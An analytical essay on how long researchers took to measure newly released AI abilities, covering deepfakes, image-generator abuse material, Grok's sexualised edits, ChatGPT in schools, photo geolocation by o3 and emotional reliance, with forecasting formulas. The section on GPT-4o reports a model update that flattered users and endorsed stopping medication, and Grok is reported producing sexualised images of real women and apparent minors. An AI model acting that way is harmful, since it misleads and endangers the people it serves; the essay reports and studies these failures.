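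On 2 November 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum for videos that put the faces of famous women into pornography, according to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report from the Dutch company Deeptrace. The news site Motherboard published the first article about the forum on 11 December, according to Know Your Meme. Most people lacked the technical skill to use the software until January 2018, when another Reddit user posted FakeApp, a program that needed only a home computer and enough pictures of the two people whose faces were being swapped. The forum had 15,000 members by 25 January, The Next Web (2018) reported.

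Companies responded to the AI-made fake celebrity porn videos within weeks. The hosting site Gfycat had begun deleting them by 31 January, according to The Next Web's *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018). On 7 February, Reddit closed the forum where they were shared, before anyone had published a test of the technique.

The evaluation lag is best measured from FakeApp's release, because ordinary users could not use the earlier software. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* dates the release to early January, and VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies* dates it to the middle of the month. Counting from the forum's opening would add about two months to the lag. The end date is harder to choose, because researchers answered different questions at very different times.

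| Question | First prominent public answer | Time after FakeApp |
|---|---|---:|
| Can software detect the videos? | Afchar and colleagues, September 2018 | 8 months |
| Do the videos fool face recognition? | Korshunov and Marcel, December 2018 | 11 months |
| How many are online? | Ajder and colleagues, October 2019 | 21 months |
| Do detectors work on unfamiliar videos? | Meta, June 2020 | 29 months |

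The dataset *FaceForensics* (March 2018) came sooner but covered a different technique. It contains about half a million images from 1,004 videos, altered with Face2Face, a research system that changes a person's expression without replacing the face. The paper's best detector classified 99.93% of uncompressed images correctly, but only 87.81% after the kind of strong compression that social networks can apply to videos. An older method fell from 99.40% to 58.16%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

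Afchar and colleagues then tested the Reddit technique. They knew of no collection of deepfakes, and making convincing ones would have taken days of computing for each pair of faces, so they downloaded 175 videos from the internet. Their better detector was right about 92% of the time on single frames, and more than 98% of the time when they averaged its outputs over all the frames of a video. Li and colleagues had already posted a detector for this technique in June 2018, based on unnatural blinking, though Afchar and colleagues believed that nobody else had built one. The test by Li and colleagues included only 49 fake videos, but counting it would cut the lag from eight months to five.

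These results measure how well the detectors worked. Korshunov and Marcel (2018), in *DeepFakes*, measured the quality of the fakes more directly by testing them on two face recognition systems. They made 320 low-quality and 320 higher-quality videos from recordings of 32 people, and released the first public set of this kind. The systems made almost no errors with genuine videos. With the higher-quality fakes, one system accepted the false identity 85.62% of the time, and the other, which was more accurate on genuine faces, did so 95.00% of the time.

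Korshunov and Marcel found that a detector comparing lip movements with speech was barely better than guessing, because the fake videos reproduced the mouth movements so well. A detector based on image quality did much better, with an error rate of 3.33% on the low-quality videos and 8.97% on the higher-quality ones. The difference was an early sign that detection would get harder as the software improved. They didn't test whether people could recognise the fakes, but recommended that someone do so.

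### How many videos, and how good the detectors were

Deeptrace reported on 7 October 2019 that it had found 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 in December 2018, according to DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019). That is a rise of 84% in about seven months, or a doubling time of about eight months if growth was steady. Pornography made up 96% of the total, and all the faces in the pornographic videos Deeptrace analysed were women's. Four websites specialising in deepfake pornography had received more than 134 million views.

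The number of videos is probably too low and the pornographic share too high. Ajder and colleagues searched large pornography sites for the word "deepfake" and used Google to find specialised sites, all in English. On YouTube, they counted only channels that mainly published deepfakes, because a plain search returned too many news reports about the subject. This method missed videos shared in private and any video whose maker did not label it, which includes every video meant to deceive. Deeptrace sold detection software, so it had a commercial interest in a large number, but the flaws in its method mostly lowered the count.

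Even a rough count could correct a mistaken emphasis in public debate, which was largely about elections and fraud. Ajder told reporters that people were forgetting the harm deepfake pornography was already doing to women (Tech Times, 2019). Deeptrace had advised on political scandals in Gabon and Malaysia in which people called a video a deepfake, but experts found no sign that either video had been altered. By 10 October 2019, California had passed measures against both political and pornographic deepfakes.

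The report also describes the spread of DeepNude, an app released on 23 June 2019 that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. After Motherboard wrote about it on 27 June, so many people tried to download it that the website failed within a day. Its makers withdrew the app, but others repackaged the software and sold it through new sites. The app had been public for only four days, which left no time to test it, yet withdrawing it did almost nothing to stop its spread.

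Facebook, now Meta, organised the largest test of deepfake detectors with several universities and companies. It needed fakes of people who had consented, so it hired more than 3,000 actors. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that training a face swap for one pair of people took about a day on one graphics processor. Training swaps for all of the more than 360,000 possible pairs among the first 857 actors would have taken almost 1,000 years of processor time. The team therefore paired actors who looked alike and trained 6,683 swaps, which took 18 years of processor time spread over more than 800 processors. The finished dataset had 104,500 fake videos, while the largest earlier one in the paper's comparison had 5,639.

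Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 detectors. The best detector was right 82.56% of the time on the public test videos. Meta then ran the detectors on 10,000 videos that no participant had seen, including some deepfakes from the internet. The winner, which had ranked fourth on the public test, was right 65.18% of the time. The runner-up had ranked 37th.

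The 98% accuracy from 2018 and the 65% from 2020 come from different tests, so the drop doesn't mean that detectors got worse. Afchar and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on videos from the same sources, while Meta deliberately used unfamiliar material and added distractions, such as face filters and changed frame rates. Meta's result is the better guide to how well detectors would work on a website. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploaded videos are deepfakes, and a detector is right 65% of the time on both real and fake ones. It would catch 65 fakes and wrongly flag almost 35,000 real videos.

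Meta and its partners announced their challenge in September 2019, about 20 months after FakeApp's release, and published the results nine months later. More than two thirds of the delay had therefore passed before they announced any work on the test.

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a later contest, whose organisers released the test videos only 24 hours before the deadline and then checked the best entries on a second, private set. The entries ranked in almost the same order on both sets, unlike in the 2020 contest, so participants had probably not tuned their detectors to the public videos.

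Researchers had demonstrated this ability well before the Reddit posts. *FaceForensics* lists several earlier systems that replaced or altered faces in video and a 2017 study by Zhou and colleagues that tested detectors on 2,010 face-swapped still images. Korshunov and Marcel trace the Reddit software to hobbyists who copied published research after it attracted publicity. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argues that governments could have followed progress in synthetic media long before people used it widely, because the technology had been in development for over a decade.

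The general ability was visible in the published papers, but nobody would have learned from them that a hobbyist could soon do the same on a home computer, or that almost all the labelled videos would be pornography. A government that had read all the research might have prepared for forged speeches instead. The failure was mainly one of attention, but there were also no measurements of the cost and skill required, which laboratory papers rarely report.

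### Image generators

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, on 22 August 2022. Its weights were public and it ran on an ordinary graphics card, so access was wide from the first day. In October, the company announced that more than 200,000 developers had downloaded it. The model came with a filter for sexual images, but users who ran it themselves could switch this off.

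Some users of the model made sexual images of children with it. The Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, an organisation that works against child sexual abuse, published the first substantial study in June 2023, ten months after the model's release. *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) reported that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse files in a sample of offenders' online communities, but that their number was growing.

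In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, reported that it had found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single forum in one month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs. The two studies are compatible, because a small share of a very large amount of material can still be thousands of images. Neither study measures the total, because both covered only places that investigators could reach.

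Stability AI had responded before either study by publishing version 2.0 in November 2022, three months after the first release. It had trained this version on data with most of the sexual images removed. Earlier versions stayed in use, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that version 1.5 still circulates widely, although its hosts eventually removed it.

When OpenAI introduced its own image generator, DALL·E 2, in April 2022, it said that it had removed explicit images from the training data to limit what the model could produce. The risk of sexual images was therefore public knowledge four months before Stable Diffusion was released. Inattention was only part of the problem, because the law also prevented the obvious test. In Britain and many other countries, a tester who tried to find out whether a model could make such images would have committed a crime by succeeding.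 The British government did not propose an exemption for authorised testers until November 2025.

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users of the social network X were replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress them, and that Grok posted pictures of the women in underwear or bikinis. Such requests multiplied around the end of December, after X made it easier to edit other people's pictures. In early January 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics published an analysis of about 20,000 images that Grok had made between 25 December and 1 January. About 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

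On 9 January, X limited image requests in public replies to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. In mid-January, X announced that it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes.

The lag was one to two weeks counting from the surge in December, and about eight months counting from the reports in May. Researchers could measure the surge within weeks because Grok posted its pictures in public, where anyone could collect a sample. Counting from December is fairer to the researchers, since use was much smaller before then, but it makes xAI look less responsible than it was. By December, the company had eight years of evidence about deepfakes and more than six months of reports about its own product.

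### Chatbots in schools

OpenAI released ChatGPT free of charge on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Pupils could use it to get an essay or homework answers in seconds, and New York City's schools blocked the site on their networks about five weeks after the launch. They lifted the ban in May.

Researchers tested ChatGPT's ability to answer exam questions almost at once, because the exams already existed. In December 2022, Kung and colleagues posted a preprint in which ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark in all three parts of the American medical licensing exam. The evaluation lag for this ability was about three weeks. Teachers, however, wanted to know whether they could recognise a machine-written essay and whether pupils who used the chatbot would learn less.

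OpenAI released a free detector for AI-written text on 31 January 2023. In the company's tests, it labelled 26% of AI-written texts as "likely AI-written" and wrongly gave the same label to 9% of texts written by people. If ChatGPT had written 20 of a teacher's 100 essays, the detector would flag about five of those 20, along with about seven that pupils had written themselves. OpenAI had warned against relying on the detector, and withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

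Evidence on learning took much longer. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reported one of the first large randomised trials of generative AI in schools in July 2024, more than 19 months after ChatGPT's launch. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023. They practised mathematics in class with their usual materials, with a GPT-4 chatbot that resembled ChatGPT, or with a "tutor" version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving the answer. All then took an exam without AI.

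| Group | Practice score, compared with usual materials | Exam score without AI, compared with usual materials |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Tutor version | +127% | no significant difference |

The plain chatbot greatly improved pupils' performance in practice but worsened it on the exam. Pupils who had used it didn't think they had learned less, so a survey would have missed the effect. The tutor version helped much more in practice and avoided the harm, but it didn't improve exam performance. The trial covered one subject at one school over a few lessons, so it can't show what years of use would do, or whether pupils who know an exam is coming would learn to use the chatbot differently.

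The trial began about ten months after the launch, and the results came out about ten months after that. The school calendar caused some of the delay, since researchers can't easily start a classroom trial in the middle of a course. Measurement accounted for most of the later part of the delay.

Researchers knew that language models could write passable text before the release of ChatGPT, which changed access to this ability far more than the ability itself. In the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues asked people to tell its short news articles from real ones, and they were right only 52% of the time. OpenAI had been worried enough about even the weaker GPT-2 to delay its full release in 2019. Schools could have asked in 2020 what homework would be worth once pupils had a program like GPT-3, but few did, probably because it was hard to get and awkward to use.

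### Locating photographs

OpenAI released o3, a model that can reason about images, to paying ChatGPT users on 16 April 2025. By the next day, users were posting examples in which it worked out where someone had taken a photograph. The model zoomed in on details such as road markings, plants or menu lettering and combined them into a guess. The news site TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI's safety report for the model did not discuss this use. OpenAI did not withdraw the feature and replied that it had trained the model to refuse requests for private information, and that finding locations could help in emergencies.

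The first systematic test appeared on 27 April, 11 days after the release. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested o3 on 50 photographs of people near features that might reveal where they were. It placed 60% of the photographs within a mile of where they were taken. In June, the investigative group Bellingcat published a broader comparison of 20 models on one set of 25 photographs. OpenAI's newest models did better than Google Lens, the image search tool investigators had commonly used.

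Fifty photographs is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the 60% success rate runs from about 46% to 74%. Even the lower figure would matter to someone hiding from a violent former partner. The test was quick because it needed only photographs with known locations and a way to measure distance, and nobody had to recruit participants or wait for an effect.

Researchers had for years measured geolocation, the ability to tell where a photo was taken, in other systems. *PIGEON* (Haas et al., 2023) describes a specialised model that placed over 40% of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the right spot and beat one of the world's best players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places. In September 2023, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 with image input listed geolocation as a privacy risk, but found that the model usually could not get closer than the right city. That finding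 was sound for GPT-4, but a year and a half later o3 could often find the right neighbourhood, and OpenAI had published no new figure. Unlike the makers of face-swap detectors in 2018, OpenAI already knew what to test, so this was a clear failure of attention.

### Flattery and emotional reliance

Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and encouraging people to depend on a chatbot are tendencies rather than capabilities. The delays in measuring them are still comparable, because the public can encounter a new tendency before anyone has measured it.

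On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used every week. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and approving of people's decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the checks the company ran on a model update before launch. The update did well on standard tests, and a small user trial suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted the numbers over the testers' impressions. It thought one cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. The user trial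 had the same weakness, because people who enjoy flattery will also rate it highly in a test.

A suitable test had been available since December 2022, when Perez and colleagues published one. They gave models a description of a user with certain political views, then checked whether the answers moved towards those views. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading chatbots in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), and showed that people sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI could have run tests like these before the launch, and said afterwards that it would add sycophancy to its launch tests.

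Emotional reliance is harder to measure because it develops over many conversations. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that tests before release generally miss some risks because the harm takes time to appear. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o named emotional reliance as a subject for further study. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to report more loneliness and dependence. The researchers hadn't assigned how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use.

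OpenAI published its first estimates of how common the problem was on 27 October 2025, giving the share of users who showed certain signs in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
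| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many people have suicidal thoughts, and some of them will mention those thoughts to a chatbot. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to detect, so a small error rate in its classification could change the totals considerably. Outsiders can't check the figures because only OpenAI can search private ChatGPT conversations, whereas they could sample Grok's public pictures within days. The public got the figures when OpenAI chose to release them, almost three years after ChatGPT launched. OpenAI also said it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models.

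### Comparing the delays

The lag was shortest where a test already existed or was easy to build. Tests using exam questions or photographs with known locations gave results in days or weeks. Researchers who had to make thousands of fake videos, gain access to criminal forums or follow pupils through a course took much longer. Companies and governments mostly responded before the first measurement, because they reacted to news reports and complaints. Their responses could be quick, but they were crude. New York's schools blocked ChatGPT and later reversed the decision, both times without evidence about its effect on learning.

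In all five cases, earlier research had shown that something similar was possible, but it usually lacked an estimate of how many people would soon be able to use the ability, and for what. That research alone doesn't make the cases predictable, because the literature describes far more abilities than ever become popular. The five cases are well known because they caused trouble, so they can't show how often an unmeasured ability spreads without harm, or how long the lag typically is.

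In the table, rows about learning and emotional reliance measure effects on people, so their lags are not evaluation lags in the strict sense.

| Case | Public access | Wide use | First systematic public measurement | Lag | First institutional response |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Face-swapped video | January 2018 (FakeApp) | Late January 2018 | June to September 2018 | 5–8 months | January 2018, Gfycat deletes videos |
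| Abuse images from Stable Diffusion | 22 August 2022 | Autumn 2022 | June 2023 | 10 months | November 2022, filtered version 2.0 |
| Sexualised images from Grok | May 2025 (first reports) | Late December 2025 | Early January 2026 | 8 months, or 1–2 weeks from the surge | January 2026, limits by X and action by governments |
| ChatGPT's exam answers | 30 November 2022 | January 2023 | December 2022 | 3 weeks | January 2023, New York schools block it |
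| ChatGPT's effect on learning | 30 November 2022 | January 2023 | July 2024 | 19 months | January 2023, New York schools block it |
| Locating photographs with o3 | 16 April 2025 | Within days | 27 April 2025 | 11 days | April 2025, OpenAI statement |
| Flattery in the GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | Immediate | None by OpenAI before withdrawal | Not measurable | 28 April 2025, withdrawal begins |
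| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | January 2023 | March 2025 | 28 months | August 2024, OpenAI names it as a subject for study |

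## How the lag affects forecasts of social impact

A new AI ability changes society in several steps. The public gets access to it, some people adopt it, and some of those people do something they wouldn't otherwise have done. The effects reach schools, courts or employers only after that. A forecaster has to estimate every step, often from evidence gathered at different times.

Take an invented city that issues 100,000 parking fines a month. It wants to know how many extra appeals it will receive once chatbots can write good ones. A simple estimate multiplies the steps together:

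**extra appeals = fines × share of drivers with access × share of those who use it × share of users who would otherwise have paid**

If 80% of drivers have access, 10% of those use the ability, and half of those users would otherwise have paid, the city will get 4,000 extra appeals a month. The table shows what the city would forecast if it got one step wrong because evidence was late or missing, but got the others right.

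| Step | The city's mistake | Forecast of extra appeals |
|---|---|---:|
| Capability | It relies on a test of an old model whose appeals always failed, so it expects nobody to bother | 0 |
| Access | It doesn't know that the ability has moved from a $200 plan, which 2% of drivers have, to the free plan | 100 |
| Adoption | It uses an old survey, from when only 2% of drivers with access used the ability | 800 |
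| Adoption | It has no survey, so it assumes that everyone with access uses the ability | 40,000 |
| Behaviour | It studies the first users, of whom only 10% would otherwise have paid | 800 |

The final social effect is even harder to estimate. The extra appeals might overwhelm the appeals office, or the office might start using AI to process them, and forecasters can't tell from its old records which will happen.

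Errors at different steps multiply. A city that used both the old survey and the study of first users would expect 160 extra appeals, a twenty-fifth of the true number. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so a forecast that turns out nearly right may rest on two bad estimates. If the city assumed that everyone with access used the ability, but relied on the study of first users, it would expect 8,000 appeals, only twice the true number.

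Evaluation lag directly affects only the capability step of a forecast, but it can delay evidence about the other steps, because nobody surveys how people use an ability without knowing it exists.

Old evidence can also make progress look slower than it is. In medical research, the average age of the tested models at publication rose by about 14 months between early 2023 and spring 2026. Studies published at either end of that 39-month period therefore tested models released only about 25 months apart on average. A forecaster who plotted the results by publication date would underestimate the rate of progress by more than a third. Plotting them by model release date removes this error.

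### How far use grows before evidence arrives

Suppose use of an ability doubles every d months, and evidence about it arrives L months after the public gets access. By then, use has grown by this factor:

**growth = 2^(L/d)**

The history of ChatGPT gives two realistic values for d. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that 10% of the US population used it weekly a little under two years after its launch, and 30% about six months later. At that rate, use doubles in just under four months. Growth was slower earlier on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, write in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology that ChatGPT apparently took about a year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. The table applies both values to four delays from earlier cases.

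| Time until evidence arrives | Use doubles every 4 months | Use doubles every 12 months |
|---|---:|---:|
| 11 days (locating photographs) | 1.06 times | 1.02 times |
| 5 months (first deepfake detector) | 2.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 months (abuse images) | 5.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 19 months (ChatGPT's effect on learning) | 27 times | 3 times |

Faster testing helps most when use is growing fast. Cutting the delay from ten months to five would reduce use at the time of publication by more than half in the fast case and by a quarter in the slow one. The time needed to respond adds to the delay. If legislators need six months to act after waiting ten months for evidence, use will by then have grown 16-fold in the fast case and 2.5-fold in the slow one.

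If use doubles every d months, more than half of all use so far took place in the last d months. A study that recruited participants in the first months after release therefore covers less than half of people's experience with an ability.

The formula fails once use starts to level off. If 10% of a population uses something today, 27-fold growth would require 270% of the population. A curve with a ceiling is more realistic:

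**use = ceiling ÷ (1 + (ceiling ÷ starting use − 1) × 2^(−L/d))**

Here d is the doubling time when use is still rare. Suppose use starts at 10%, can't rise above 60%, and has a d of four months. After ten months it will be about 32%, which is 3.2 times its starting level instead of the 5.7 times that steady doubling would give. After 19 months it will be about 51%, which is five times its starting level instead of 27.

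The delay matters even when the growth factor is lower. In this example, use is already at more than four fifths of its maximum by the time the 19-month evidence arrives. The evidence can still help people change how they use the ability, but it comes too late to affect whether most of them start.

Total use also depends on how much each person uses language models. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* concludes, from limited data, that individuals are probably using them much more intensively than before. Total use can therefore keep doubling after the number of users has levelled off, but it can also fall once the novelty wears off.

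### Acting early or waiting for evidence

David Collingridge described the underlying problem, which he called the dilemma of control, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In a passage quoted by the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018), he wrote: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." He argued that by the time the need is obvious, the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive.

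One of his examples was the car. In 1908, society could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution cars would cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that control gets harder later because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and groups that benefit from it resist changes.

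Testing capabilities sooner solves only part of this problem. An engineer could have measured the exhaust of one car in 1908, but the damage depended on how many people drove decades later. Similarly, a chatbot test measures what the chatbot can do for one user, not how many people will use it or what they will stop doing as a result.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Abilities change quickly, while evidence of their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that doesn't work or does harm, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Collingridge argues mainly that control becomes harder with time, but the evidence dilemma would exist even if it didn't, because harm can build up during the wait.

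The growth formula helps show when waiting is the worse bet. Suppose an ability may or may not be harmful, and conclusive evidence will take ten months. If it is harmful, it does damage at a rate of one unit a month at first, rising in line with use. A rule introduced now would prevent all of that damage, but would waste 10 units if the ability turned out to be harmless. Acting now has the lower expected cost when:

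**chance of harm × damage during the wait > chance of no harm × 10**

If use doubles every four months, the damage during the wait adds up to about 27 units, and the government should act at once if it puts the chance of harm above 27%. If use doubles every 12 months, the damage is about 14 units and the threshold rises to 42%. Two officials who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about the rule because they expect use to grow at different rates.

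This calculation simplifies real decisions. The rule may prevent only some of the damage, and there is no common unit for comparing lost learning with the harm a ban does. A mistaken rule does less harm if it is easy to lift, as with New York City's block on ChatGPT in schools, which lasted about four months. The calculation also assumes that the evidence will arrive on time and settle the question, which the evidence from the small biology trial and METR's second productivity trial did not do.

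### The case that there is time to learn

The best-known case for patience is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025. They have since defended it in their newsletter, which now has the same name. According to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. They expect its effects to be profound but mostly gradual.

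*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a talk at the World Bank, uses software to illustrate four stages on the path from invention to effect. Developers create a language model, then a company builds a code editor that uses it. Some individuals start making simple apps with the editor, and eventually people and institutions adapt, perhaps to a world in which everyone has personalised software.

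Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on later stages. People need time to learn a tool and change their habits. Organisations may have to restructure, and laws may have to change, which often requires many parties to agree. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the disadvantages of not modernising it are plain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because benefits and harms come from use, society has many chances to shape them after an ability appears. If they are right, a test that arrives a year late may still come before most of the effects.

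Having access to AI is very different from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Surveys by the American Medical Association found that about 11% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and about 12% in 2024.

But slow adoption can end quickly, as it did with thinking models. With GPT-5, OpenAI added a switch that chooses a model automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models then rose dramatically. Users didn't have to learn anything or change a habit. A forecaster who had attributed low use to slow human learning would have expected years of gradual growth.

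Consumers have also taken up chatbots much faster than most earlier technologies. Epoch AI extended the historical trend in how quickly American households adopt technologies, and estimated that one introduced in 2022 would typically take around ten years to spread. Its estimates for reaching 10% and 70% of households differed by about five years. ChatGPT passed 10% weekly use in under two years.

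In *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, Evans thinks the comparison is somewhat unfair, because ChatGPT is a website and its users didn't have to buy a thousand-dollar device or wait for broadband. He is also puzzled that only 5% to 15% of people use it every day if it is as useful as its supporters believe. Both points weaken the claim that chatbots have already transformed daily life. But since users already have the devices and connections they need, there is also reason to expect the next ability to spread quickly.

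In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may come slowly at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. The objection matters for forecasts because the history of electricity or the car is a good guide to AI only if the same obstacles continue to apply. Narayanan and Kapoor believe they will, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, where better technical design can't remove them. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

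The time available to learn about an effect depends on who has to change before it appears. A hospital needs new procedures, training and legal advice to reorganise its work around AI, and researchers can study the change as it happens. A person needs none of these to ask a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine. Low average use also offers little protection when a product has very many users, because 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025 was about 8 million people. I find the argument for patience convincing for employment and productivity, but not for harms that individuals can cause or suffer on their own.

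Narayanan and Kapoor think measurement matters. They complain that the two sides disagree even about the present, such as how fast people are adopting AI, and that forecasts are of little use while nobody can settle such questions. Time to learn is useful only if somebody collects evidence during it, and Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their own leaderboard of AI agents into an early warning system for abilities that could have large effects.

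### What a prompt capability score leaves out

Even if every test appeared on the day of a model's release, and forecasters knew what the model could do, they could still badly misjudge how much it would change society. Software is a good example because programmers adopted AI early and leave records of each stage of their work.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

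| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A forecaster who expected releases to rise as much as commits would predict an increase of 180% instead of 30%. A forecast based on lines of code would be much less accurate.

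Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra code would be useless without a matching increase in human work. For a single stage at which both inputs start at 1 and count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

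**output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)**

If code rises to 2.8 and human work stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but output levels off with any weights as long as the inputs are this hard to substitute for each other. A better coding model would then have little effect on output until it could also take over some of the reviewing, and a test of coding alone can't show whether it can.

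Even fewer gains reached the people who use software. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, though it hardly changed on one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased on any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

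The developers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have adopted it because they were about to start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by comparing trends before adoption and applying the same method to tools without AI. They couldn't measure quality directly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. If AI mainly helps with that kind of software, the increase in releases understates the benefit.

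Individual gains from AI also don't always lead to higher company profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Eight in ten said AI had made them more productive, and the share whose organisations were expanding AI across the business had risen from 38% to 44% in a year. But only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before.

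That share doesn't measure the size of the effect, since a company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 4% would be counted the same way in both years. But the share reporting a significant impact of at least 5% of profit was also flat, at about 6%. The answers are personal judgements, and developers in METR's first trial misjudged even their own speed. Profit is an incomplete measure of social impact. If all the firms in an industry cut their costs and then compete on price, customers benefit but profits may not change.

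Even specialists disagree about what a capability result implies for society. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The survey asked what would happen to AI progress and to society under several hypothetical conditions. METR ran it because people who accept the same measurements of AI's research ability still disagree about whether the economic effects would be transformative. Publishing the measurements earlier wouldn't settle that disagreement.

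### How forecasters have erred

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. The largest test of this began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 participants on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. The questions also covered subjects such as climate change and pandemics, and across all of them superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate.

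Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the experts had given a probability of 21.4% to the result that models reached on MATH, a set of competition problems, 25% to the result on MMLU, and 43.5% to the result on QuaLITY, which tests understanding of long texts. No single result proves a mistake, since an event with a 25% probability should happen a quarter of the time. The chance of all three happening would be about 2% if they were independent, but general progress in AI raises all three scores, so the evidence of a mistake is weaker than that figure suggests.

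Forecasters still seem to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that, judging by recent benchmark results, the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Late measurement probably explains little of this. The best scores on well-known benchmarks are public within days, so the forecasters could look them up. Their mistake was mostly about how fast the scores would rise. A study of biological risk comes closer to showing an effect of the lag. The institute reports that most of the biosecurity experts it surveyed did not expect AI to cross a particular threshold until 2030, but that AI had crossed it in early 2025. Experts who learned this late would have been counting on several years of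 preparation that they didn't have.

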